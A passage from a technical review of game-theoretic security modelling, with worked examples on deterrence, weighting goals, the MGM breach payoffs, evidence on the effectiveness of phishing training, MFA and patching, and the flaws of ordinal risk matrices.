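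The attacker's costs can be included in the same way, but the value of the game is then no longer a guaranteed limit on the defender's expected loss. Suppose the buffer overflow costs the attacker 1 to prepare. Subtracting this from the first column gives 2 and 5 in place of 3 and 6. The defender now patches with probability 0.6, and the value is 3.2. But the attacker's expense does not reduce the defender's loss. Against this strategy, the overflow causes an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 and remote access causes 3.2. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is still (0.4, 0.6), so the defender's average loss remains 3.6, but the worst case rises from 3.6 to 4.2.

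### When the attacker's payoffs matter

That estimate becomes useful if the attacker can observe the defender's strategy before choosing. If the defender publicly commits to patching slightly more than 60% of the time, the overflow is no longer worth its cost, so the attacker uses remote access and the defender loses about 3.2 instead of 3.6. The zero-sum shortcut fails here because the defender's choice now influences the attacker's, and the defender has to know what the attacker values to exploit that influence.

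In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, Wu and Amin (2018) study the advantage of moving first for an operator who protects facilities such as road links. Both attack and defence have costs, and the attacker may decide not to attack. When the two sides move simultaneously, the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. This is no longer true when the defender moves first, and the defender may then be able to deter every attack.

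Suppose an attack on a single facility costs the attacker 2 and does damage of 10 if it succeeds, while full protection costs the defender 3. If both sides move at once, the defender protects the facility with probability 0.8, the attacker strikes with probability 0.3, and the defender's expected total cost is 3. If the defender instead visibly commits to a probability just above 0.8, the expected gain from an attack falls below 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is what the attack costs, so a rational attacker stays away. The defender's expected cost is then only that of the protection, about 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

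Deterrence can justify protection that costs more than the damage it prevents. In this example, deterrence is worthwhile as long as full protection costs less than 12.5. But it depends on the estimate of the attacker's costs. If the attacker strikes anyway, the defender's expected cost is 2.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, whereas protecting the facility every day would have kept it to 3. Wu and Amin assume that protection never fails, but note that their method extends to imperfect protection.

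Separate payoffs are also necessary when a penalty for the attacker brings the defender no matching benefit. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that detection saves the defender as much in future attacks as the attacker loses. That assumption fails if the attacker fears prison but another attacker would soon take over. Extortion also requires separate payoffs, because the victim and attacker may both prefer a ransom payment to a long shutdown. The zero-sum strategy still limits the defender's loss in these situations, but it does not predict what the attacker will do.

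### Several goals at once

Most organisations want to protect several things, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. Panaousis and colleagues rate the damage from a breach in each of three network layers. The public-facing layer is rated highest for reputational damage, because visitors would see a defaced website, and the private layer is rated highest for data loss. The table shows their ratings and the weighted totals for two organisations. The first uses the paper's weights of 0.8 for data loss and 0.1 for each of the others. The second puts the 0.8 weight on reputation, as a payment company that stores little customer data might.

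| Network layer | Data loss | Reputation | Disruption | Total, data first | Total, reputation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-facing | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Private | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, every layer would score 3. The ranking of the layers therefore comes entirely from the weights, which the organisation chooses.

Weights have a clear meaning only when the goals share a scale. Rass and colleagues recommend defining one ordered set of loss categories, deciding what each category means for each goal, and placing all losses in them. They illustrate weighting with a company considering up to five backup power supplies. With security and cost weighted 60:40, the best number lies between two and three, so the company only needs to compare two and three.

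The ratio alone does not settle such a question, because the answer also depends on how each goal is scaled. Suppose expected outage losses are $100,000 without backup and halve with each unit, and that each unit costs $10,000. If both goals are in dollars, weights of 60:40 on outage losses and spending favour three units. If the company instead rescales each goal so that its largest value is 100, each unit's cost counts as 20 points, while $10,000 of outage losses counts as 10, and the same weights favour two units. In dollars, 60:40 means that avoiding $1 of outage losses is worth spending $1.50, which a manager can judge more easily than the bare ratio.

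Weighting also weakens the zero-sum guarantee, which applies only to the weighted total. If that total is at most 3.6, the loss on a goal with a weight of 0.8 can be as high as 4.5, while the loss on a goal with a weight of 0.1 can reach 36.

Some goals should not be traded off against others. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* gives the example of a factory robot that must above all avoid injuring people, with cost and correct operation as lower priorities. The defender first solves the game for injuries alone and finds the lowest risk that any strategy can guarantee. The defender then minimises losses on the next goal using only strategies that keep the injury risk at that level, and so on down the list. Each step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and its result becomes a constraint on the next.

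Strict priority needs no exchange rate between goals, but it can lead to extreme choices. Suppose two designs both guarantee an injury risk of 1%, and one costs 50 and the other 30. The defender chooses the cheaper one. If the cheaper design's risk were 1.01%, the defender would have to pay 20 more to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A lower-priority goal also affects the choice only when several strategies tie on the higher ones. In the game with losses 3, 4, 6 and 2, only one strategy guarantees an expected loss of at most 3.6, so adding a second goal would not change the choice.

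### Payoffs from the MGM Resorts breach

Few models take their payoffs from a real incident. Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, use the 2023 attacks on two casino companies. Intruders got past MGM Resorts' login checks by deceiving its help desk over the phone. MGM refused to pay a ransom and shut down its systems, which disrupted reservations, room keys and slot machines and cost more than $100 million. Caesars Entertainment paid a ransom estimated at $15 million.

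In the model, the defender either immediately isolates parts of the network or keeps monitoring, and the attacker either proceeds or gives up. Isolation has a fixed cost, while the cost of monitoring during an attack is the probability that the attack succeeds times the expected loss.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 0.739 | A standard exploitability score of 2.87, divided by its maximum of 3.887 |
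| Attempts per year | 0.5 to 2, most likely 1.14 | The authors' range |
| Direct loss | $80m to $120m, most likely $94m | The authors' range, fitted to MGM |
| Legal, regulatory and reputational loss | $5m to $40m, most likely $15m | The authors' range |
| Expected loss | $92.58m | Average of 10,000 simulated years |
| Cost of isolation | $15m | Caesars' ransom |
| Attacker's prize | $15m to $30m | The demand made to Caesars |
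| Attacker's expenses | $50,000 to $250,000 | The authors' assumption |
| Probability that an attack is under way | 2% on any day | The authors' assumption |

Isolation is worthwhile when the probability that an attack is under way exceeds 15 / (0.739 × 92.58) = 0.219. A single alert from a reliable detector, assumed to catch 90% of attacks and have a 3% false-alarm rate, raises that probability from 2% to 38%. Under the model, the defender would therefore have isolated the network after one alert.

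The cost of isolation is the weakest input, because a ransom does not measure the cost of disconnecting systems. MGM's losses came largely from its own shutdown. Earlier and narrower isolation might well cost less, but the Caesars payment does not show how much less. In the paper's tests, a cost of $5 million lowers the threshold to 0.073 and $35 million raises it to 0.511, so one alert is no longer enough to justify isolation. Above about $68 million, isolating the network is never worthwhile in the model.

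The success probability is also doubtful. The exploitability score measures how easy a weakness is to exploit, and dividing it by its maximum does not give a frequency of success. The paper describes the attack as having the greatest possible ease of access, which would imply a probability of 1 under this method. Hossain and Calboreanu test values of 0.45 and 0.92 and get thresholds of 0.360 and 0.176 respectively.

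The model also appears to count this probability twice. The simulation multiplies attempts per year by 0.739 to obtain the expected loss, and the payoff then multiplies that loss by 0.739 again. The yearly number of attempts does not belong in the payoff either, since the decision concerns an attack that may already be under way. The averages of the two loss ranges add to $113.5 million per successful attack. Using this figure in the payoff, multiplied by 0.739 only once, gives a threshold of 0.179.

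That correction matters less than the assumed 2% starting probability that an attack is under way. With 1.14 attempts a year, 2% is right only if each attempt lasts about six days. If attempts last one day, the starting probability is about 0.3%, and a single alert raises it to only 9%. This is below both thresholds, so the defender in the model would keep monitoring.

The threshold depends only on the defender's two costs, but the attacker's prize and expenses also matter if both sides choose simultaneously. The attacker then proceeds with probability 0.219, which leaves the defender indifferent between isolating and monitoring. Because the prize is so much larger than the expenses, the defender must isolate the network at least 97% of the time to make the attacker indifferent too, and each isolation costs $15 million.

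## How control effectiveness enters the model, and how well it is known

The loss formula in the previous section gives the same result whether effectiveness is the probability that a control stops an attack or the share of the loss that it prevents. A firewall that blocks 80% of attacks and a backup that saves 80% of the data in every attack both reduce an expected loss from 10 to 2. But the firewall's owner loses 10 in one attack out of five, while the backup's owner loses 2 in every attack. Below, effectiveness means the probability that a control stops an attack, written e, unless otherwise stated.

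Léveillé and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, ask an analyst to rate each control's effectiveness from 0 to 1 for every security objective of every asset. They criticise earlier methods for relying on success probabilities that nobody is likely to know in practice, but their own ratings determine the payoffs in much the same way, and they leave the method of rating to the analyst.

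### Two assets and one unreliable control

Suppose a defender has two assets, worth 10 and 6, and one control that can cover only one of them at a time. The control stops an attack on the covered asset with probability e, and an attack on the other asset always succeeds.

| Defender's expected loss | Attack on first asset | Attack on second asset |
|---|---|---|
| Cover first asset | 10(1 − e) | 6 |
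| Cover second asset | 10 | 6(1 − e) |

If the defender covers the first asset with probability p, an attack on it causes an expected loss of 10(1 − ep), and an attack on the second causes 6(1 − e(1 − p)). Setting these equal gives p = (4 + 6e)/(16e) and an expected loss of 7.5 − 3.75e. When e is below 0.4, this value of p exceeds 1. The attacker then prefers the first asset even if the defender always covers it, so the defender should always cover it, and the expected loss is 10(1 − e).

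| Effectiveness e | Probability of covering the first asset | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 5.63 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 8 |

A weaker control should therefore be concentrated on the more valuable asset, because it takes more coverage to make that asset as unattractive as the other one. The attacker's strategy does not depend on e as long as e is above 0.4. The attacker chooses the first asset with probability 0.375, because covering either asset then reduces the average loss by the same amount for any e (10 × 0.375 × e for the first and 6 × 0.625 × e for the second).

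Overestimating or underestimating e can increase the defender's loss. A defender who believes e is 0.8 when it is 0.5 covers the first asset too rarely and can lose 6.56 instead of 5.63. A defender who believes e is 0.5 when it is 0.8 covers it too often and can lose 5.4 instead of 4.5.

### When the average is enough

Suppose the defender does not know e but thinks that 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. For any p, an attack on the first asset causes an expected loss of either 10(1 − 0.2p) or 10(1 − 0.8p). The average is 10(1 − 0.5p), the same as if e were known to be 0.5, and the same holds for the second asset. The defender should therefore cover the first asset with probability 0.875 and expect to lose 5.63.

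The argument works for any matrix game in which every cell has the form a + be. For any fixed mixed strategies, the expected loss also has this form, A + Be, so its average over e is A plus B times the mean of e. A modeller can therefore replace e by its mean if losses are linear in e, both players care only about the average loss, and neither learns anything about e before choosing.

The last condition is easy to violate. If both players learn e before they move, the expected loss is 8 when e is 0.2 and 4.5 when e is 0.8. The average is 6.25, compared with 5.63 when neither player knows e, because the attacker always attacks the first asset when the control is weak. If only the defender learns e, the loss stays at 5.63, since the attacker's choice cannot depend on e. If only the attacker learns it, the expected loss is higher than 6.25.

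Players also learn about e from experience. If one attack gets through the control, the probability that e is 0.8 falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the mean of e falls to 0.32. That is below 0.4, so the defender should cover the first asset with certainty in the next round.

Whether the players are risk-neutral matters less for a single attack. When e is a probability, the attack either succeeds or fails, and its overall chance of success depends only on the mean of e. Uncertainty about e matters when the same control faces many attacks. On average, five of ten attacks get through whether e is known to be 0.5 or is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. But the probability that at least eight get through is 0.05 in the first case and 0.34 in the second, which should matter to an organisation that can survive five break-ins but not eight.

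Fielder and colleagues represent uncertainty about effectiveness with a bell curve centred on the most likely value and cut off at 0 and 1. If the most likely value is 0.9 and the standard deviation before the cutoff is 0.2, the cutoff lowers the mean to about 0.80, which doubles the expected loss. A comparison of results with and without uncertainty should therefore keep the mean fixed, or it will also include the effect of a weaker control.

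### Controls that fail together

Losses stop being linear in e when several controls protect the same asset. Two controls that each stop half of attacks let through 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if they fail independently. If they always fail together, they let through 50%, which is no better than one control. Two malware scanners that rely on the same list of known threats, or two login checks that the same help desk can reset, may come close to always failing together. The intruders at MGM Resorts exploited this second kind of weakness.

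The combined success rate of two controls depends on how their failures are related, as well as on their individual success rates. If the controls have effectiveness e₁ and e₂, the share of attacks that gets past both can be as high as the smaller of 1 − e₁ and 1 − e₂, and as low as 1 − e₁ − e₂, or zero if that is negative. Dependence between failures makes a larger relative difference when the controls are more effective. Two controls that each stop 90% of attacks let through 1% if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together.

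Uncertainty about a control's effectiveness, e, can create dependence between failures. Suppose two copies of a control fail independently for any given e, but share the same unknown e, which is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Together they let through 64% of attacks if e is 0.2 and 4% if it is 0.8, for an average of 34%. A modeller who used the mean of e, 0.5, would calculate 25%.

In the two-asset game, suppose the defender has two controls with e = 0.5 and can put both on one asset or one on each. If the controls fail independently, the defender should put both on the first asset with probability 0.36 and otherwise put one on each, for an expected loss of 4.09. If they fail together, a second control on the same asset adds nothing, so the defender should always put one on each, for an expected loss of 5. In this game, wrongly assuming independence does not increase the expected loss,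 but it makes the defender underestimate that loss by almost a fifth.

Published models differ in how they combine controls. The formula that Fielder and colleagues print for choosing several controls adds up their effectiveness. Two controls with e = 0.5 would then stop every attack, which is true only if each works exactly when the other fails. A third such control would make the expected loss negative. Léveillé and Jaskolka include dependencies between controls, but these record that one control requires another, not that two controls fail together.

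### Phishing training in randomised trials

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Training against them is one of the few security controls that researchers have tested in randomised trials, since an employer can choose at random who receives it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months of 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw an error page if they were in the control group, and one of four kinds of training page otherwise.

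Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the type of email and other differences, Ho and colleagues estimated a 9.5% reduction, or an effectiveness of about 0.1 if effectiveness means the share of clicks prevented.

The attacker chooses the email, so the average is the wrong input for a game. The table compares click rates for four of the ten emails, with the four training groups averaged.

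| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% | 67% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% | 26% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% | 10% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | 1% |

These are raw rates, so the reduction for any single email is less certain than the overall figure. Still, training made almost no difference to the email that fooled the most people, and an attacker who tested several emails would choose that one.

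The attacker may also need only one click to break in. If 20 people receive an email and each independently has a 0.10 probability of clicking, the probability that at least one clicks is 0.88. A control that cuts each person's probability by 9.5% lowers this to 0.85, so it would prevent about a tenth of the clicks but only about 3% of the break-ins. In the trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

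Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who had completed an interactive session were later 19% less likely to click than those who had not, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. They also found no relationship between clicking and how recently an employee had taken the centre's compulsory annual security course.

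Lain and colleagues' earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and assigned half of them to training. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the control group. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training reduced clicks slightly, but according to Ho and colleagues it worked no better than emails warning of the consequences of failing another test. The benefit may therefore come from the reminder rather than the content of the training.

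The wider literature is more favourable, and most of the 142 papers covered by *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* reported positive effects. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference partly to laboratory studies in which volunteers spend several minutes on the material, and partly to workplace studies without a control group. In those workplace studies, click rates can fall simply because the later emails are less convincing. The randomised trials are the better guide for a model of an ordinary office.

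### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of login records to determine which accounts intruders had taken over, and the researchers used the results to estimate the rates for all accounts. Intruders took over 0.0079% of accounts with multi-factor authentication and 1.0071% of those without it, so the risk was 99.22% lower for accounts that used it.

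The paper also stresses that more than 99.99% of the protected accounts stayed secure. That figure does not measure effectiveness, because about 99% of the unprotected accounts stayed secure too.

A game-theoretic model needs the probability that the control stops an attempted attack, and a second part of the study comes closer to measuring this. The researchers found 7,861 protected accounts where attackers had the correct password and tried to use it. Multi-factor authentication stopped 98.6% of these attempts. It failed in 1.66% of cases when the code came by text message and in just under 1% when the user had Microsoft's authenticator app. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app, but that percentage is the relative difference between the failure rates. The values of e are close, at 0.983 for text messages and 0.990 for the app.

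Effectiveness also depends on the type of attack. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which login challenges stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. A payoff table with a column for each of these attacks needs a different value of e in each column.

### Patching and insurance claims

Insurers can compare an organisation's controls with the claims it later files. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies of controls in real organisations, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, and much of its evidence comes from insurers and brokers. In one of the most detailed studies, the insurance broker Marsh asked organisations about eleven controls. For each control, Marsh divided the probability of a claim among organisations without the control by the probability among those with it. If the control caused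 the whole difference, its effectiveness would be one minus the inverse of this ratio.

| Control | Ratio of claim probabilities | Implied effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing unneeded services and insecure settings) | 5.58 | 0.82 |
| Restricting administrator accounts | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| Monitoring of individual machines | 2.23 | 0.55 |
| Security training | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 0.36 |
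| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 0.31 |

Effectiveness here means the share of claims prevented. Across the 18 studies, the reviewers rank a smaller attack surface (fewer ways in from outside) as the strongest protection, followed by fast patching. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unrepaired critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to file a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supports or patches were 3.69 times as likely.

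The choice of product can matter as well. Among customers of At-Bay, another insurer, 0.19% of those running Microsoft's Exchange email software filed a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. If the defender in a game can choose the supplier, "email server" would therefore be too broad a category.

Multi-factor authentication has an effectiveness of about 0.99 in Microsoft's data and 0.31 in Marsh's, where it came last of the eleven controls. The reviewers suggest that some organisations introduce it only partially, or that Marsh's customers face more capable attackers. Microsoft's figure is also for single accounts, while Marsh's is for whole organisations. If an attacker has stolen 50 passwords at one company, and the second check fails independently in 1.44% of attempts, the attacker gets into at least one account with probability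 0.52, even though every account has the control. A modeller whose columns are attacks on a whole company should therefore not use a figure measured on single accounts.

The ranking also differs between studies. Risk Academy's *Incident response, MFA, and EDR rank as top controls* reports that multi-factor authentication was among the best controls in a later study by Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company.

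### Why the measurements can mislead

Organisations that adopt a control differ in other ways from those that do not. One study in the review found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help anyone restore encrypted files, so the more likely explanation is that organisations that use it also have good recovery plans. Marsh's ratios are open to the same objection, because Marsh examined each control separately and did not adjust for the others. The bias can also make controls look less effective than they are. Banks, for example, buy the best controls but still suffer many attacks because they are attractive targets.

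A company's size can hide the effect of its security controls. Among web hosting companies, the number of IP addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Attackers who move to easier targets make a control look better than it is. Suppose 100 attackers each choose one of 100 companies, half of which have a control that stops half of all attacks. If the attackers choose at random, about 25 attacks succeed at the protected companies and 50 at the others, so comparing the two groups gives the correct effectiveness of 0.5. Now suppose 40 of the 50 attackers at protected companies switch to unprotected ones. Five attacks succeed at the protected companies and 90 at the others, so the same comparison gives an effectiveness of 0.94, even though total successful attacks have risen from about 75 to 95. If every company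 then adopted the control, the attackers would have no unprotected companies to switch to, and half of their attacks would succeed.

The inflated figure is useful to a company that wants to know how much safer it will be while others remain unprotected. It is the wrong input for a game because the game already accounts for the attacker's choice of target. In the two-asset example, a defender who used 0.94 instead of 0.5 would expect to lose about 4 but could lose 6.8.

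The review describes a test of Cyber Essentials, a British scheme of basic controls, in which researchers applied 200 randomly chosen vulnerabilities to four imaginary companies. The controls at least partly countered 98.5% of the 137 vulnerabilities that affected the companies. However, real attackers choose which vulnerabilities to exploit, and the researchers assumed that the companies installed every patch promptly.

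Commercial interest affects which results become public. Microsoft employees wrote the study of Microsoft accounts, and the reviewers think it unlikely that a vendor would publish evidence against its own product. Industry reports also often omit details of their methods. The reviewers are somewhat reassured that the results favour hardening and prompt patching over any particular product. More evidence exists for controls that are easier to measure. Scanners can inspect an organisation's web and mail servers from outside, but studying internal controls requires its cooperation, so a lack of evidence for an internal control does not show that it fails.

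### How fast estimates age

Estimates of effectiveness lose accuracy at different speeds. The effect of training fades fastest. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which employees' scores on security quizzes returned to their pre-training level after four or five months, and one in which the gain disappeared after a month. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* excludes studies from before 2017 because ransomware has since changed the threats, but notes that hardening and patching have been useful for decades.

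*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck showing more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams can no longer decide what to patch first from severity scores alone, and also need to know which flaws attackers use and which machines are exposed.

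Exploitation has grown more slowly. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited a similar share, 1.3%, of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI.

Some of the 495 vulnerabilities were published years earlier, so the 1.4% is not the probability that attackers will exploit a new one. According to VulnCheck (2026), attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 by the end of that year, whereas a 2021 study cited in the review put the share that attackers ever exploit at around 5%. Zero Day Clock, a public website, tracks the numbers of published and exploited vulnerabilities but deliberately does not calculate the ratio. More organisations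 can now register vulnerabilities, so the number published can rise without any change in what attackers do. Reported increases in exploitation also differ. Garrity reports an increase of 10% over the previous six months, while *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google figure of almost 100%.

These percentages describe which vulnerabilities attackers have chosen, not how well a patch works, so multiplying a payoff by 1.4% would count the attacker's choice twice, as in the previous section. How well patching works depends more on timing. Garrity found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers were using by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Tenable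 (2026), citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time organisations take to install a patch rose from 32 to 43 days.

These figures allow an estimate of e as the probability that an organisation installs a patch before attackers first exploit the flaw. If patches always come too late for flaws exploited by the day of publication, and patching and exploitation each have a constant daily probability for the rest, the older figures give e ≈ 0.63 and the newer ones e ≈ 0.58. The estimate is crude because the two sources cover different periods and organisations, and the first attack anywhere is seldom on the organisation in question. In the two-asset example, this fall in e would raise the probability of covering the first asset from 0.77 to 0.81 and the expected loss from 5.15 to 5.34.

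## Using low, medium and high ratings as game inputs

Few organisations have measurements of their own controls as good as those from the phishing trials. Most ask staff or outside experts to rate each risk in words such as low, medium and high. A modeller has to turn these words into numbers to use them in a game, and the method chosen can determine the defender's strategy.

### How a qualitative assessment is made

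BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a typical procedure in its *Standard 200-3* (2017). Assessors go through a list of threats to each system, starting from a catalogue of 47 basic ones. They estimate how often each threat will occur and how much damage it will do, given the controls already in place or planned. They look up the resulting risk category in a matrix, then rate the threat again with any additional controls and compare the two ratings to check that those controls work.

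Other standards prescribe less. ISO 27001, for example, mostly states the result an organisation should reach, not how to reach it, so practice may vary greatly between companies (Brunner, 2020, *Risk Management Practices in Information Security*). CERT Bayern, the Bavarian state's computer security team, advises organisations in its guide *Umgang mit Risiken* to fix their criteria in advance so that assessors are consistent. Rass gives an example with six numbered categories, and the table shows the top four.

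| Category | Stolen intellectual property | Reputation | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (3) | €10,000 to €50,000 | Significant loss of customers | Damaged property, no injuries |
| Medium (4) | €50,000 to €200,000 | Noticeable loss of market share | Light injuries |
| High (5) | €200,000 to €1 million | Possible loss of market lead | At least one severe injury, with a chance of full recovery |
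| Critical (6) | Over €1 million | Possible bankruptcy | Permanent harm to at least one customer |

Such a table makes it much clearer what "medium" means. It also contains value judgements, since it gives a customer's severe injury the same rating as the theft of designs worth €200,000.

Even with clear categories, an expert may not be able to choose just one. In Rass and colleagues' sample assessment of patching, the cost is "low to medium", since the machine may have to restart, and the effectiveness is "low or high". A modeller could use an intermediate value for the cost, but not for the effectiveness, because of the possible back door described in the first section. The expert also notes that a patch is "not always available", which describes a frequency that a modeller might be able to calculate from the vendor's release dates.

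### The case for ratings

The main argument for ratings is that data are scarce. Rass and colleagues point out that reliable statistics exist for only a few kinds of incident, and that experts may find it easier to say "high risk" than to give a figure. According to *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), security engineers cannot rely on past statistics as safety engineers often do, because one newly discovered vulnerability may change the whole assessment.

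A second argument is that precise figures look more reliable than they are. According to Rass and colleagues, both BSI and ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, recommend qualitative assessment, and BSI explicitly warns against precise probabilities because readers may mistake an estimate for an objective fact. Neither rejects numbers altogether. BSI's standard describes risks as predictions that often rest on calculations, and it lets organisations use another established method if that suits them better. Rass and colleagues list ISO 31000 among the standards that use the formula damage × likelihood.

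*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* uses the lightning example from the section on payoffs, which it takes from a 2012 conference paper by I. Münch, as a reason to avoid precise estimates. The example's figures multiply to about one cent, not the 12 cents printed, but a more serious problem may be that the article gives no area or period for the probability of 1.24 in a million. A rate of 1.24 strikes per square kilometre per year equals 1.24 in a million per square metre per year, so the figure may describe a single square metre. If it does, a building that covers 1,000 square metres has an expected repair bill of $12.40 a year, a thousand times as much. A rating of "low" would have hidden this problem, because readers would have had no number to check.

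Engineers who plan lightning protection calculate the risk numerically. The standard published by DIN, Germany's standards organisation, defines this risk as the probable average annual loss, including injuries and failed electronics as well as damage to the building. According to VDE Verlag's *DIN EN 62305-2 VDE 0185-305-2* (2013), the user sets a tolerable limit and then selects protection that brings the risk down to it. Lightning is therefore a poor argument against using numbers, though it is an easier case than an intruder because it doesn't respond to the defence.

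### How risk matrices reverse rankings

The strongest objections to ratings concern the arithmetic that people do with them. A risk matrix combines ratings for frequency and damage into a single rating for risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, from vague category names to the years that may pass before anyone learns whether a rating was right.

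Many of the problems arise because low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which ranks items without showing how far apart they are. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so multiplication makes sense. Krisper argues that replacing "high" and "low" with 3 and 1 does not make their product meaningful.

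The practice is still common. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) rates likelihood and impact from 0 to 9 using a questionnaire from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. One attack gets a likelihood of 5.875, which counts as medium, but the three decimal places come from arithmetic on the answers, not from detailed knowledge of the attack. An early report by Rass, *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015), praises the formula likelihood × damage for its "compatibility with any nominal or numerical scale", but a nominal scale only sorts items into kinds, so the product has no meaning there.

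Krisper takes an example from Cox in which ratings rank two fuel leaks in the wrong order. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, a US military standard, both arguably fall into the highest frequency category. The small spill counts as negligible, so its risk is medium, while the large one counts as marginal or critical, so its risk is high. But the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The ranking is wrong because the top frequency category includes both 840 spills a week and one spill a week.

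In Krisper's second example, a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week scores 2 × 3 = 6, while a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4 × 1 = 4, even though it leaks more. Krisper understates the difference by putting the car's leakage at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200. Half a litre a week is 26 litres a year, so the plane leaks almost eight times as much.

How often such errors occur depends on the risks. Krisper reports a finding from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that matrices can do worse than random when frequency and damage are negatively correlated, which means that frequent events tend to do little harm and rare ones a lot. A small case shows how this can happen. Let frequency f and damage d run from 0 to 1, and let each count as high from 0.5 upwards. The matrix rates a risk as low if neither factor is high, medium if one is, and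 high if both are. Now suppose that f + d = 0.75 for every risk the organisation faces:

- If d is between 0.25 and 0.5, then f is too. The matrix rates the risk as low, but f × d is between 0.125 and 0.141.
- For any other d, one factor is high and the matrix rates the risk as medium, but f × d is at most 0.125.

The matrix ranks every pair of a low and a medium risk in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would get half right. It would do better than chance if the risks were spread evenly over the table. Network attacks may well be closer to the first case, since spam and automated scans are constant but mostly harmless, while long intrusions are rare and can be ruinous.

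A better matrix reduces the problem without removing it. Cox sets out conditions for consistency, one of which is that every risk rated high must exceed every risk rated low. With three equal steps on each axis and three possible ratings, only one matrix meets his conditions. It rates a risk as high only if both factors are high, and as low if either factor is low. Yet it rates a probability of 0.3 with the maximum damage of 1 as low, although the risk is 0.3. It rates a probability and damage of 0.4 each as medium, although the risk is only 0.16.

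A game avoids part of this trouble because the attacker's strategy supplies the likelihood of each attack. The experts then need to rate only the losses, and Rass notes that this reduces the matrix to a list. The modeller should also keep ordinary likelihood ratings out of the cells. According to the railway paper, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology bases likelihood partly on the attacker's intent, so such a rating would count the attacker's choice twice. But a mixed strategy still requires the modeller to average losses, and an ordinal scale does not support averages either.

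### Recoding the ratings changes the strategy

Suppose experts rate the losses in a small game as follows.

| Defender's loss | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Row one | Medium | High |
| Row two | High | Low |

Let L, M and H be the numbers the modeller chooses for low, medium and high. If the defender plays row one with probability p, the expected loss is pM + (1 − p)H against the first attack and pH + (1 − p)L against the second. Setting these equal gives:

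p = (H − L) / ((H − L) + (H − M))

The ratings establish only that L is less than M and M is less than H. Any three increasing numbers fit that order, but different choices lead to different strategies. The last column shows how much the defender could expect to lose with each strategy if the true losses were 1, 10 and 100.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Probability of row one | Worst expected loss |
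|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 67.0 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 0.52 | 52.9 |
| 1, 90, 100 | 0.91 | 90.9 |
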